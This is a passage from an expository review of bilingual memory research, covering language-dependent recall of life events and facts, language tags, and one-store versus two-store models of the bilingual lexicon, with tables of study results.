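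Another possibility is that the language people speak brings a culture to mind, and that culture shapes what they recall. People who belong to two cultures tend to see themselves and the world through whichever culture the situation evokes, which is called cultural frame switching. Ross, Xun and Wilson tested this in 2002 with Chinese-born students in Canada, who described themselves in more collective terms when they answered in Chinese. Sorokina describes two studies that found a similar pattern in recall. In a 2004 study by Marian and Kaushanskaya, Russian–English bilinguals told more self-centred stories in English, and in a 2010 study, Chinese–English bilingual children gave more detailed and self-focused accounts in English than in Chinese. If speaking Russian made Marian's students feel more Russian, memories that suited that sense of themselves may have come to mind first.

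Her second experiment limits how much this can explain. A single English word in a Russian conversation made English memories more likely, although the student was still talking to the same person in Russian. It seems unlikely that students changed their whole cultural outlook for one word and changed it back for the next. Culture could still account for part of the larger effect of the interview. In their introduction to bilingual episodic memory, Schrauf and colleagues suggest that language and culture work together. As someone begins to recall an event, a few words from it come back and bring up more words in the same language, which keep the search within one language and culture.

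Participants who guess what an experimenter hopes to find may produce it. Someone who hears Russian words in an obvious memory experiment, for example, might decide to talk about Russia. Marian therefore told her students that she was studying storytelling, and when she asked them afterwards, none had realised that the study was about memory. But because they thought they were providing samples of Russian narrative, students may have passed over the first event that came to mind and picked one that was easier to tell in Russian. They might have avoided describing a high-school prom, for instance, if they had never talked about proms in Russian.

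The second experiment helps here too, because the language of the cue word made a difference even when the language of the story stayed the same. The choice of a convenient story can't explain that, though it might explain some of the effect of the interview. Kanaya, Pezdek and Marsh (2015), in *The language dependent recall effect influences the number of items recalled*, randomly assigned 39 Spanish–English bilinguals to write about one childhood event and one recent event, either all in Spanish or all in English. Because each participant used only one language, they had less reason to suspect that the study was about language. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues list this study among the successful replications.

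All of these groups are small. Marian had 20 and 24 students from one university, Matsumoto and Stanny had 18 participants, and Schrauf and Rubin had eight in their study of inner language. Small groups matter less when each person is tested in both languages and so serves as their own comparison, and Marian's main differences were large enough to rule out chance. The size of the effect is much less certain. It could be smaller in people who have lived with both languages since birth, because no period of their lives belongs to one language alone. A shortage of memories can't explain the null result from 1998, since twelve people responded to 100 words each. Marian's explanation for it is reasonable, but nobody has sorted those participants' memories by the language of the event to test it.

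### Detail, emotion and the loss of a first language

The language people use to recall an event may also affect how much they remember and how the memory feels. In 1993 Javier, Barroso and Muñoz had five bilingual speakers describe life events in both languages, and the accounts were richer and more elaborate in the language spoken during the event. Otoya's participants rated their childhood memories as clearer when they told them in Spanish. Sorokina describes a study of 19 Spanish–English bilinguals who talked about traumatic childhood events. The participants agreed that telling the story in the original language brought back more emotion, and one woman said she could see the accident in front of her when she used that language, but not when she used English.

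Two things could explain these reports. A memory may feel more vivid in the language in which the event took place, or a first language may be more emotional than a second, whatever the memory is about. Childhood events can't distinguish between these explanations because they took place in the first language. Events that took place in the second language would show the difference. If matching the language to the event matters, a native Spanish speaker's memory of a car crash in Chicago should feel more vivid in English. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues describe therapists who use the emotional distance of a second language, switching to it when a patient finds a memory overwhelming and back to the first language when the patient might benefit from feeling more.

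Schrauf and Rubin's eight participants showed no such differences. They rated their memories about equally for emotion, visual detail and the sense of reliving the event, whether the memory came in the language of the session, in the other language or without words. But the memories being compared were of different events. Testing whether language changes a memory requires asking the same person about the same event in both languages. Michèle Koven did this by having Portuguese–French bilinguals tell the same personal stories in each language. The two versions differed in how emotionally involved the speakers were, how they presented the characters and how much speech they quoted.

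A more detailed story does not necessarily reflect a more detailed memory. Pavlenko (2003), in *Eyewitness memory in late bilinguals*, points out that people who speak only one language also tell different versions of a story to different listeners. She compared how Russians and Americans recalled scenes they had watched. Russians who had learned English as a second language sometimes mentioned privacy and personal space, ideas for which English has ready terms and Russian does not. Russians who had learned English only as a foreign language gave accounts like those of people who spoke only Russian. Two witnesses might therefore see and remember the same thing, but only one might mention that a man had invaded a woman's personal space.

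If memories depended strictly on the language they were formed in, people who lost that language should lose the memories too. Sorokina tested this with 35 young adults in the United States whose first language was Russian. Twelve had kept their Russian, 13 had partly lost it and ten had largely lost it. All the participants recalled life events, both freely and in response to cue words. Sorokina then compared how detailed, vivid and emotional the memories were, and how sure the participants were that the events had happened.

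People who had partly lost their Russian were less confident in their vaguer Russian memories than those who had kept it. But the ten who had lost the most still recalled vivid and detailed events from their Russian-speaking years. They said they thought about these events often, and many of the memories now came to them with English words. Sorokina concludes that they had re-encoded the events in English by going over them in that language. She could study only the memories that people still had, and they may have forgotten others along with their Russian.

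## Recalling facts in two languages

Facts are easier to study than life stories. Experimenters usually can't check a life story, and they have to trust people to say which language they were speaking when the events happened. Facts usually have right answers, and an experimenter who makes up the facts also controls which language people learn them in.

### A statue with a raised arm

An American asked to name a statue of a person standing with one arm raised and gazing into the distance will probably say the Statue of Liberty. A person who grew up in China may think of a statue of Chairman Mao. In 2007, Viorica Marian and Margarita Kaushanskaya put this question to 20 Mandarin–English bilinguals, whom they also asked to name four lakes. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that language-dependent memory extends from life events to general knowledge.

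The participants were 32 years old on average. They had begun learning English at 11 or 12 and had lived in an English-speaking country for five and a half years. They rated their spoken Mandarin at 4.8 out of 5 and their spoken English at 3.35, so as a group they were unbalanced bilinguals.

Each participant answered three sets of 16 questions, half of each set in Mandarin and half in English. The many-answer questions asked for four lakes, actors or tourist attractions. The two-answer questions included the one about the statue and one about two lovers who died because their families disapproved (Romeo and Juliet, or Liang Shanbo and Zhu Yingtai). Another asked where and when Japan launched its first attack in the Second World War. People who learned their history in English tend to say Pearl Harbor in 1941, and people who learned it in Mandarin tend to say Lugouqiao, near Beijing, in 1937.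 The one-answer questions asked for facts such as the capital of Illinois or Sichuan province.

For the first two kinds of question, the table shows how often participants gave answers that they had learned in each language.

| Kind of question | Answer learned in | Asked in Mandarin | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many answers | Mandarin | 76% | 45% |
| Many answers | English | 16% | 41% |
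| Two answers | Mandarin | 72% | 49% |
| Two answers | English | 28% | 51% |

All four differences between the last two columns are large, and the pattern for the many-answer questions held from the first lake or actor named to the fourth. Participants answered 73 per cent of the one-answer questions correctly, and a matching language made no reliable difference to accuracy. On the researchers' 0-to-1 measure of effect size, the effect of matching was 0.80 for many-answer questions, 0.66 for two-answer questions and 0.04 for one-answer questions. Participants did recall facts they had learned in Mandarin faster when the question was in Mandarin (3.7 seconds against 5.6), though this difference passed only the more lenient of two statistical tests.

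Marian and Kaushanskaya call all of these percentages accuracy, but the two-answer figures add up to 100 in each language (72 + 28 and 49 + 51), so they evidently measure which answer people chose. A participant who said "Mao" in Mandarin counted as having recalled the Mandarin fact and missed the English one, even if she could also have named the Statue of Liberty. The many-answer figures add up to 92 and 86, so they too mostly reflect a choice. When the question was in English, participants still gave slightly more answers from Mandarin than from English. Only the one-answer questions tested whether people could recall a fact at all.

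People might also choose differently for reasons unrelated to memory. A participant who hears a question in Mandarin may assume that the experimenter wants Chinese examples. She may know the name Cary Grant only in English and so skip him in Mandarin. Cultural frame switching may also explain the difference. The researchers asked participants about both the language and the culture in which they had learned each answer, but the two differed too rarely to analyze separately.

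The researchers also had to work out afterwards which language participants had learned each answer in. They chose questions whose answers people would most likely have learned in one language, and checked with participants at the end. Neither method is certain, because a child in China can read about the Statue of Liberty in a Chinese schoolbook, and an adult who tries to remember which language she learned something in may infer it from the topic. To reduce the first problem, the researchers made most of the English one-answer questions about local matters in the Midwest, such as which Chicago train line runs between Howard and 95th Street.

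Mistakes in sorting the facts would make a real effect of matching look smaller. With only 20 people and eight one-answer questions in each language, a modest effect could also have gone unnoticed. The result is therefore weak evidence that language doesn't affect one-answer questions, but it suggests that any effect is much smaller than for questions with a choice of answers.

### Why a single right answer leaves less room

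The ratio rule predicts this difference. The same calculation as for Marian's interviews shows that a matching language multiplied the strength of an answer by 1.6 on the two-answer questions and by 2.1 on the many-answer questions. A match therefore seems to affect which lake people name roughly as much as which childhood memory they recall.

Now suppose that a match always doubles an answer's strength. The table below uses invented strengths. "Everything else" means wrong answers and the possibility that nothing comes to mind, and its strength doesn't depend on the language of the question.

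| Question | Strengths without a match | Chance of the Mandarin-learned answer in English | Chance in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statue with a raised arm | Mao 10, Liberty 10 | 10/30 = 33% | 20/30 = 67% |
| Capital of Sichuan, well learned | Chengdu 20, everything else 1 | 20/21 = 95% | 40/41 = 98% |
| Capital of Sichuan, half forgotten | Chengdu 1.5, everything else 1 | 1.5/2.5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |

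Changing the language of the statue question strengthens one answer and weakens the competing one, so people become twice as likely to answer "Mao". In the second row, Chengdu has no strong competing answer, so doubling its strength makes it only three percentage points more likely.

The third row shows that language can affect recall even when a question has only one correct answer, unless the fact is also well learned. If every participant had the same moderate chance of answering each one-answer question correctly, a doubling should have raised accuracy from about 66 to about 80 per cent. The much smaller effect makes more sense if participants knew some of the facts very well and had never learned others. Someone who has never heard that Springfield is the capital of Illinois won't recall it in any language.

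Marian and Kaushanskaya offer a similar explanation. A person needs some further basis for choosing among several correct answers, and the language in which she learned each one can provide it. She doesn't need this when only one answer is correct. But this explanation doesn't predict the third row, in which a half-forgotten fact with one correct answer is easier to recall in the matching language. Testing the third row requires facts that people have only just learned.

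### Learning invented facts

In 2006 Marian and Caitlin Fausey taught 24 Spanish–English bilinguals invented facts about biology, chemistry, history and mythology, some in Spanish and some in English. Because the facts were invented, participants could not have learned them earlier in the other language. Culture can't easily explain the results, since invented facts about chemistry aren't tied to either culture.

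Ten of the participants were balanced bilinguals. They answered the following shares of the questions correctly.

| | Tested in Spanish | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in Spanish | 73% | 60% |
| Learned in English | 53% | 67% |

The table pairs each language of learning with each language of testing, so the effect of matching can be separated from the effect of a weaker language. Participants averaged 70 per cent when the languages matched and 56.5 per cent when they did not, a difference of 13.5 points. They averaged 63 per cent on tests in Spanish and 63.5 per cent on tests in English, so neither language put them at a disadvantage during the test. They remembered somewhat more of what they had learned in Spanish.

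These results resemble the third row of the invented example. Under the ratio rule, the odds of a correct answer were 1.8 times as high with a match, both for the Spanish material (73/27 against 60/40) and for the English material (67/33 against 53/47). This factor is again near two, although with ten people, such close agreement between the two materials is partly luck.

A score can fall because people give no answer (an omission) or a wrong answer (a commission). For the balanced bilinguals, a language mismatch added about 10 percentage points of omissions and fewer than 3 of commissions, so about three quarters of the loss came from unanswered questions.

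Tulving and Pearlstone's reasoning about category names implies that some of the facts participants missed after a change of language were available but not accessible, provided that the two sets of questions were equally hard. The split between omissions and commissions is less informative than it looks because it also depends on how willing people are to guess. Someone who half remembers an answer may say "I don't know" in one experiment and guess in another.

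The 14 unbalanced bilinguals showed no such benefit from matching. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that working in the weaker language placed extra demands on these participants, which made language a less noticeable cue among the many things that varied between learning and testing. The participants may also have translated the weaker-language material into their stronger language as they learned it. They would then have stored a fact taught in English partly in Spanish, so a test in English would not have truly matched what they learned.

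Both explanations are reasonable, but a comparison of ten people with 14 is weak evidence for a general rule about proficiency. The Mandarin speakers in the 2007 experiment were also unbalanced, and matching strongly affected their answers. Marian and Kaushanskaya compared those whose ratings in the two languages differed by more than a point with those whose ratings were closer, and the two groups behaved alike. They thought the groups might have been too similar for a difference to show.

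*Emerging Bilingualism* (Esposito, 2014) argues that accounting for language competence appears to resolve the conflicting findings on language-dependent recall. Competence may well help explain them, but the direction of its effect isn't consistent. In Esposito and Baker-Ward's 2016 study of life events, the less proficient bilinguals were the ones whose memories changed with the language.

A larger experiment supports the matching effect itself. In *The cost of changing language context*, Bilgin, Adıgüzel and colleagues (2023) gave fictional stories to 137 native Turkish speakers who had learned English as a second language. One group read and recalled the stories in Turkish, another did both in English, and the other two read in one language and recalled in the other. People recalled the stories more accurately when the language stayed the same, whether it was Turkish or English.

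Bilgin and colleagues had more than five times as many participants as Marian and Fausey, although each person experienced only one of the four combinations. Their result is hard to attribute to weak English, because participants who read and recalled in English did better than those who read in English and recalled in their native language. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues describe the participants as highly proficient in both languages, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with less proficient people.

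### When one language is simply weaker

Someone who learns a fact in Mandarin may struggle to recall it in English because she learned it in a different language, or just because her English is weaker. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if it also tests facts learned in English. If the problem is weaker English, she should struggle to recall those facts in English too. If the problem is the change of language, she should recall them more easily in English than in Mandarin.

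The response times from 2007 show why this matters. On the many-answer questions, participants took 5.03 seconds to give a first answer learned in Mandarin when the question was in Mandarin, and 8.84 seconds when it was in English. For answers learned in English, they took 4.27 seconds in Mandarin and 4.17 seconds in English. Suppose that a match saves b seconds and that a question in English costs w extra seconds whatever the answer:

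Answers learned in Mandarin: b + w = 8.84 − 5.03 = 3.81

Answers learned in English: b − w = 4.27 − 4.17 = 0.10

Solving these gives b = 1.96 and w = 1.86. By this estimate, a match made recall about two seconds faster and a question in English made it about two seconds slower, so the two effects cancelled out for answers learned in English. Marian and Kaushanskaya concluded that matching speeds up recall only in the stronger language. The calculation suggests that matching may speed up recall in both languages, but that slower recall in the weaker language hides the benefit.

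It also casts doubt on the two-second advantage for one-answer facts learned in Mandarin. If people take about two seconds longer to answer in English anyway, because it is their weaker language, that could account for the whole advantage. The estimate can't prove this, since it comes from a different set of questions and assumes that the two effects add up. But the researchers' overall analysis found a reliable benefit of matching only for which answers people gave, not for how quickly they gave them.

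People can recall less of what they study in a weaker language, even when they are tested in that language. In 2018 Vander Beken and Brysbaert had Dutch-speaking students study short factual texts in Dutch or in English, their weaker language, and tested them in the language they had studied in. The students recalled less from the English texts when they had to write down what they remembered, but they did about as well in both languages on true-or-false questions.

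According to Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, a 2020 study by Vander Beken and others found that when people's second language is weak, being tested in it lowers their scores more than matching the study and test languages raises them. Suppose, for example, that matching adds 13 points to a student's score and being tested in English takes away 20. After studying a text in English, she would score seven points higher if the test were in Dutch.

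Recent studies of recall and recognition show that a weaker language doesn't always make memory worse. In *Bilinguals have better recall for code-switched information*, Salig, Valdés Kroff and colleagues (2026) played short stories and conversations to 177 Spanish–English bilinguals, most of whom preferred English. Participants then retold each in whichever language they liked. They recalled 57 per cent of the details from stories in English and 42 per cent from those in Spanish, and people with larger Spanish vocabularies recalled more of the Spanish. Since participants chose the language of the retelling, the difference probably reflects how well they knew each language. The Spanish story always came after the English ones, so tiredness may also have contributed.

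But when speakers switched from English into Spanish mid-sentence, listeners recalled 55 per cent of the details in those sentences, compared with 45 per cent in the all-English sentences around them. Salig and colleagues think bilinguals learn to treat a switch as a sign that something important is coming, and so pay closer attention. Spanish, the weaker language, seems to have helped memory in this case because it stood out.

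Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Bilingual Proficiency Effects on Word Recall and Recognition*, found that Chinese students recognised words better in English, their weaker language, than in Chinese. The students studied 60 common words in one of the two languages and then picked them out from among 60 new ones in the same language. They recognised 87 per cent of the English words and 72 per cent of the Chinese ones, and they mistook fewer of the new English words for old ones (11 against 17 per cent). In a further experiment, students recognised the English words better even when they saw pictures in place of words. When students had to recall the words without any cues, they did not do reliably better in either language.

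Wang and colleagues suggest that a Chinese student has come across the English word "lion" less often than its Chinese equivalent, so fewer old memories compete with the memory of the experiment. This is cue overload again, and here it gives an advantage to the language people have used less.

Students also had fewer false memories in their weaker language. In the recall experiment, 7 per cent of the words they gave in Chinese had not been on the list, against 2 per cent in English. *Lengua y congruencia lingüística afectan el desempeño en tareas de memoria verbal* (Sarli, Caputo and Justel, 2026) reports a similar result for 80 pupils aged 14 to 18 at a bilingual school in Argentina. The pupils watched a scene from *101 Dalmatians* in Spanish or English and then learned 36 related words in one of the two languages. Those who learned the words in English recalled fewer words that had not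 been on the list.

Sarli and colleagues expected pupils to remember more when the film and the words were in the same language. On the immediate tests the all-Spanish group did best, but the all-English group showed no similar advantage. The experiment varied whether the film and the word list were in the same language, but pupils learned the words and took the tests in the language of the list. It therefore provides little evidence about the effect of changing languages between learning and testing. The groups were also existing school classes, so other differences between them are harder to rule out.

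A weaker language can hinder people when they listen as well as when they answer. Chou, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Discourse-Level Information Recall in Early and Late Bilinguals*, played English news reports to 49 Chinese students who were training as translators and interpreters. Half had begun learning English at about seven on average, and the others at between ten and eleven. The early learners recalled more than the late learners, both when they retold one report in English and when they retold another in Chinese. Differences in spoken English can't explain the Chinese result, because both groups were answering in their native language. The late learners must have taken in less of the English report or forgotten more of it before they spoke.

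### Multiplication tables and exact numbers

Arithmetic questions have one correct answer, which is the same in every culture. One author of the encyclopedia entry, who went to school in Argentina, can recite the multiplication table in Spanish but cannot recall it in English. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues note that bilingual students are generally better at mathematics in their native language, so here too researchers have to separate the effect of matching the language of learning from the effect of being weaker in one language.

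In 2013 Saalbach and colleagues trained 39 secondary-school students on multiplication and subtraction problems over four days, in either German or French, and then tested them in both languages. Students did worse on both kinds of problem when the language changed. People do much of their multiplication from memory but more often work out subtractions, so the language change probably affects more than memorised answers. Kempert and colleagues (2011) and Volmer and colleagues (2018) also found that students were slower and less accurate when the test was in a different language from the teaching. In Kempert's study, students who were highly proficient in both languages benefited most when the teaching and test languages matched, which agrees with Marian and Fausey's result for invented facts.

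Elizabeth Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin found in 2001 that the effect of language on recall depends on the type of information. They taught Russian–English bilingual students new arithmetic problems and new facts about history and geography, some in each language, and then tested them in both. The students retrieved exact numbers more efficiently in the language of training, both in sums and in the historical and geographical facts. They retrieved approximate numbers and facts without numbers equally well in both languages.

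The last finding appears to conflict with Marian and Fausey's, in which recall of facts about biology and mythology did depend on language. Spelke and Tsivkin's students may have practised their facts more thoroughly, which would make those facts similar to the well-learned capital of Sichuan, for which a language match makes almost no difference. But recall of exact numbers within the same kind of material still depended on language, so practice can't be the whole explanation.

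Spelke and Tsivkin infer that people use a particular language to represent large exact numbers but not approximate ones. A child who recites "siete por ocho, cincuenta y seis" a hundred times may store the Spanish words themselves, much as the child on holiday stored a French song. A question in English then gives her the right numbers but not the Spanish words that begin the line. She may still get to 56 by translating the question into Spanish, reciting the line and translating the answer back, but this takes longer and gives her more chances to make a mistake.

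## Language tags and the question of one memory store or two

Most knowledge isn't tied to the words of one language the way a recited multiplication table may be. Someone who learned about Qinghai Lake in Mandarin can describe it in English, so she must have stored more than a string of Mandarin words. But if being asked in Mandarin makes her more likely to name the lake, she has probably also stored something that connects it with Mandarin. Psychologists call this a language tag, which is information stored with a word or memory that identifies the language it belongs to or was encountered in.

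The term "language tag" can cover quite different things. A woman may remember that a word she read this morning was in French. She also knows that "cheval" is a French word, which helps her avoid saying it in an English sentence. And she may know a nursery rhyme only in French, but she needs no tag for it because its words are French.

### Remembering which language a word was in

In 1970 Walter Kintsch showed bilingual people a long series of words, some of which were repeated later in the same language or in translation. Depending on their instructions, participants could call a word "old" only if it had appeared before in the same language, or if it had appeared before in either language. They could also say whether the language had changed. They had evidently stored both the meaning of each word and its language.

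Kintsch's participants knew that the language mattered. MacLeod (1976), in *Bilingual Episodic Memory: Acquisition and Forgetting*, tested whether people remember a word's language when they have no reason to. He showed 20 words to 32 French–English bilinguals, who answered a quick yes-or-no question about each one and didn't expect a memory test. Half of them judged the word's language, with questions such as "Is the word in English?", and half judged whether it stood for something living or nonliving. They then recalled 273 words in total, only three of them in the wrong language. When MacLeod showed them each word next to its translation, the people who had judged meaning picked the one they had seen earlier 97 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for those who had judged language.

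These scores may not reflect a separate record of the language, because a person choosing between LEMON and CITRON may just recognise the printed word she saw a few minutes earlier. MacLeod also notes that people remember the language of whole sentences less well, and that bilinguals reportedly often forget which language they learned a fact in. Such forgetting adds to the doubts about experiments that ask participants to name the language of each memory.

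People may also partly guess the language. In *False Memories in Native and Foreign Languages*, Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo (2021) showed 56 Russian speakers with good English a one-minute video of a car robbery. Participants then read two witness reports, one in Russian and one in English, each with five false details. They accepted false details about equally often from either report, but they more accurately identified which ones came from the English report. When they misidentified a false detail's source, they tended to choose the Russian report rather than neither report. The two reports supposedly came from different witnesses, so participants may have remembered the witness as well as the language.

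MacLeod's other experiment tested whether people can remember a word's meaning after they have forgotten which language it was in. Twenty-three students of French learned 20 pairs of a number and a noun, such as 48–FLAG, with half of the nouns in English and half in French. Five weeks later they recalled 33 per cent of the nouns in the right language and only another 3 per cent in translation. MacLeod then gave them a new list to study once. Some numbers kept their original noun, some got its translation (DRAPEAU for FLAG), and the rest got an unrelated noun in either language. The table covers only the pairs that students had forgotten.

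| Noun on the new list | Share recalled after one more study |
|---|---|
| The original noun | 70% |
| Its translation | 59% |
| An unrelated noun in the original language | 34% |
| An unrelated noun in the other language | 41% |

A student who had forgotten FLAG still learned DRAPEAU more easily than an unrelated word, so she must have kept some of the meaning. Keeping the word in its original language made no reliable difference, but the experiment had only about 75 forgotten pairs in each row and could have missed a modest benefit.

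In earlier experiments, Thomas Nelson had found no such benefit when he replaced a forgotten word with a synonym, such as AUTO for CAR. MacLeod therefore concluded that "flag" and "drapeau" lead to a single concept and are more closely related in memory than synonyms are. On his account, people store the meaning in a form that belongs to neither language, along with a language tag that they may forget before the meaning.

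### Choosing words in the right language

Speakers also need to know which language a word belongs to when they aren't trying to remember a particular occasion. An English–French bilingual who reads PAIN has to work out whether it means suffering or bread. French and Jacquet (2004) report in *Understanding bilingual memory* that many experiments indicate bilinguals start to activate words from both languages even when they are using only one. This raises the question of how they keep to a single language.

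The Bilingual Interactive Activation model, or BIA, is a computer simulation of how people recognise written words. It keeps the words of both languages in one vocabulary and adds a node for each language. When the French node is active, it suppresses all the English words, and the English node does the reverse. The model reproduces how similarly spelled words in one language affect the recognition of words in the other, as well as the results of experiments with words like PAIN, which means "bread" in French.

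French and Jacquet object that the BIA doesn't explain where its language nodes come from. Its designers put them in, and they work much like a tag on every word. A later version, BIA+, largely overcomes this problem. French had also built a small neural network without tags, which learned to predict the next word in a stream of three-word sentences such as "boy lifts toy" and "femme soulève stylo". Each language had 12 words, and nothing marked where a sentence ended or the language changed. Developers also train large language models to predict the next word.

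After 20,000 sentences, the network's internal representations of the words had separated into an English group and a French group. Information about which words tend to follow which was enough to separate them. The activity patterns for the two groups still overlapped heavily, so it is hard to say whether the network had one memory store or two.

A language tag may have nothing to do with language-dependent memory. A person can know that "lake" is an English word without knowing which language she was speaking when she first heard of Lake Michigan.

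### Memories that depend on the exact words

If people store some material as words of one language, translating the cue should make that material harder to recall. Norvilas (2019) tested this in *Bilingual Access of Single and Paired Words* with young adults in Toronto and Chicago who had learned Lithuanian at home but now spoke English better.

The first 36 participants studied single words, half in each language, and then saw a related cue for each word. The cue for SLEEP, for example, might be "bed" or its Lithuanian translation, "lova". Participants recalled an average of 7.5 words out of 18 when the cue and the word were in the same language and 8.0 when they were not. A second experiment, with 72 words, also found no advantage for the matching language, either immediately or a day later.

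The result changed when another group of 32 studied the words in pairs, such as bed–SLEEP. On the first test they recalled about 10.5 of 32 words when they saw the original cue, but 8.1 when Norvilas had translated it. In the last experiment, 16 people read the pairs but heard the cues. The difference was larger, with about 9.5 words recalled for original cues and 5.4 for translated ones.

Since the printed form of the cue no longer mattered, Norvilas attributes the difference to meaning. Someone who studies chair–CUPBOARD may picture a chair to stand on, then think of a chair to sit on when she later hears the Lithuanian "kėdė". Tulving and Thomson thought the same kind of shift made people fail to recognise WATER. But when she hears "chair", she hears the English word she studied, and she may well have heard it in her mind as she read the pair. She could therefore have stored a link to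 the word itself, as a child does when she learns a rhyme.

Memory for exact numbers is more likely to be memory of the words themselves, because it's hard to see how 56 could mean something different in Spanish than in English.

### From separate stores to shared concepts

Much of this research began with the question of whether a bilingual person has one memory store or two. In the 1950s, Uriel Weinreich, and Susan Ervin and Charles Osgood, distinguished compound bilinguals, whose two languages share one set of meanings, from coordinate bilinguals, who have a separate set for each. In the 1960s, Paul Kolers argued that a word and its translation stand for the same abstract concept. Others thought the two words had similar but separate concepts. MacLeod designed his five-week experiment to decide between these views.

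The early experiments gave contradictory results. One finding seemed to favour two stores. When people learn several similar lists of words, they usually remember the later lists less well because the earlier ones interfere. Changing the language between lists reduces the interference, as one would expect if the new words go into a different store. But French and Jacquet point out that changing the topic, for example from animals to furniture, has the same effect in people who speak only one language, and nobody takes that as evidence of a separate store for each topic.

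Another argument came from repetition priming, in which seeing a word makes people faster at recognising it later. Reading "chien" in a French list doesn't make an English–French bilingual faster at recognising "dog", and some researchers took this as evidence for separate vocabularies. But this kind of priming depends heavily on what a word looks like, and two English synonyms that look different may not prime each other either, even though they belong to the same vocabulary.

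Paivio, Clark and Lambert (1988), in *Bilingual Dual-Coding Theory and Semantic Repetition Effects on Recall*, still found support for separate stores. French–English bilinguals recalled words from lists that repeated some items exactly, some in translation and some as same-language synonyms. If a word and its translation leave two independent traces, seeing both should give a person two chances to recall the idea. The researchers concluded that their results generally agreed with this prediction. In their account, the two languages have separate but connected verbal systems that both connect to mental images, so "lake" and its French translation can still bring the same picture to mind.

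By then, most researchers had begun to distinguish words from concepts. A word can make a related word in another language easier to recognise, as "chien" can for "cat", which suggests that the languages share concepts even if they have separate vocabularies. Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart built on this idea in their revised hierarchical model of 1994, which links two vocabularies to each other and to one shared conceptual store. The links vary in strength. Words in the first language are strongly linked to their concepts, but words in a weak second language are not, so a beginner in French may get from "cheval" to the idea of a horse through the English word. As her French improves, she relies less on translation. The unequal links also help explain why translating from the first language into the second differs from translating in the other direction.

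Critics objected that the structure of bilingual memory seemed to change with the type of word. Results differed between concrete and abstract words, between nouns and other parts of speech, and between words that look alike in both languages and those that don't. Heredia and Brown (2012) discuss a rival, the distributed model, in which the organisation of memory depends on word type.

Assuming separate vocabularies was a further weakness, because the main reason for doing so was that translations don't prime each other. By 2004, according to French and Jacquet, most researchers accepted that a bilingual person's two languages share concepts, and opinion had moved heavily, though not entirely, towards a single large store. Even if people did have two vocabularies, they wouldn't necessarily keep facts in two stores.

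### Two tests with opposite results

Durgunoǧlu and Roediger (1987), in *Test differences in accessing bilingual memory*, showed why the dispute had been so hard to settle. They had Spanish–English bilinguals study words under identical conditions, then tested their memory in different ways. Participants appeared to have a separate store for each language on one test but a single store on another.

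The evidence for two stores came from word fragment completion, a test in which people fill in the missing letters of a word. A participant should find it easier to complete H_R_E if she recently read "horse". If she read "caballo", she has met the same concept, but the letters don't help. Durgunoğlu and Roediger found that the benefit was specific to the language in which the word was studied.

Free recall, in which people report whatever they remember without cues, was the test that pointed to one store. Its results were mostly independent of language. People can recall a list by thinking back over its ideas, so it matters less whether an idea appeared as "horse" or "caballo". Recognition appeared to involve both kinds of processing, which seems reasonable because a word can seem familiar for its spelling or its meaning.

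The word-fragment results alone could suggest that bilinguals have two memory stores, while the free-recall results alone could suggest that they have one. Since the study conditions were the same, the difference must come from what each test requires. Durgunoǧlu and Roediger thought it might be impossible to determine the number of stores from such experiments. They preferred the principle of transfer-appropriate processing, according to which people do better on a test the more it requires the mental operations they used while studying. This principle resembles encoding specificity but applies to what people do as well as to what the cue contains.

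Test scores depend on both what people stored and how they search it, so different combinations of the two can produce the same score. A person with one store could remember both the look of "horse" and its meaning. She would show a language-specific effect when completing word fragments, where only the look helps, and a language-independent effect in free recall. A person with two stores could show the same pattern if she automatically translated each word she read and put its meaning in both stores. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would need a test on which translating should make a difference, such as one that leaves no time for it.

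Using several tests helps only if we know what each one measures. Francis, Fernandez and Bjork (2010) studied a priming task in which people name members of a category, and found that several mechanisms contributed to it. A language-dependent result may therefore come from only one part of the task.

### False memories that cross from one language to the other

Mistakes can show that two languages share meanings, which correct answers often can't. People who study "fountain", "bridge", "pool", "boat", "swim" and "fish" often falsely remember seeing "water", which was not on the list. If a Spanish speaker studies the list in English and then falsely recognises "agua", she can't be remembering the sight or sound of that word, so something she took from the English words must have led her to it.

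Beato, Suarez and colleagues (2023), in *False memory in between-language conditions*, found only six studies of such errors. The table gives the share of these unstudied words that participants accepted after the language had changed. Under strict instructions, they were to accept a word only if they had studied it in the language of the test, while under lenient instructions they were to accept any word they had studied, in either language.

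| Participants | Instructions | Studied in first language | Studied in second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 Japanese–English | Strict | 65% | 69% |
| 30 English–French | Strict | 39% | 25% |
| 20 English–Spanish | Strict | 38% | 33% |
| 119 English–Spanish | Lenient | 87% | 80% |
| 90 Spanish–English | Strict | 15% | 15% |
| 90 Spanish–English | Lenient | 48% | 39% |

Some of these errors are guesses, but in several experiments people made so many that guessing is unlikely to explain them all. In four of the six rows, people made more errors after studying in their first language, although the researchers tested only two of these differences statistically. Beato and colleagues connect this with the revised hierarchical model, in which first-language words have stronger links to their concepts. Reading those words should therefore bring related concepts to mind more easily.

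The two groups of 90 students in Spain also show people using a language tag. The group given lenient instructions accepted between 39 and 48 per cent of the words, while the group given strict ones accepted only 15 per cent. Many in the strict group evidently remembered that the related words had been in the other language, and so rejected a word that might otherwise have seemed familiar. The comparison isn't exact, because the groups contained different people.

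A defender of two stores could reply that "fountain" leads to "water" within the English store, and that people then translate "water" as "agua". These errors therefore show that meaning gets from one language to the other easily, but they can't show whether the two languages have separate stores.

How people organise their recall also doesn't settle whether bilinguals have one memory store or two. When people recall a mixed list, they tend to group related items, for example by naming all the animals in a row. *The effects of bilingual language proficiency on recall accuracy and semantic clustering* reports that 128 Spanish–English bilinguals did this equally in their first and second languages, and interprets this as evidence of shared associations. But someone with two separate stores could also have learned in each language that horses and cows are animals.

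French and Jacquet describe many brain imaging studies in which the two languages activated overlapping areas, and work suggesting that people may process meaning in the same areas whichever language they are using. The results varied a good deal between individuals and depended on proficiency and the kind of processing the task involved. This overlap is only limited evidence for a shared store, because different groups of nerve cells within the same area could respond to each language.

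### How one store can produce language-dependent recall

A shared conceptual store might seem to imply that the language of a question shouldn't matter. But the store holds more than concepts, because people also remember something of the circumstances in which they learned things. Combining this with the ratio rule gives a simple account of what happens when someone hears a question in Spanish:

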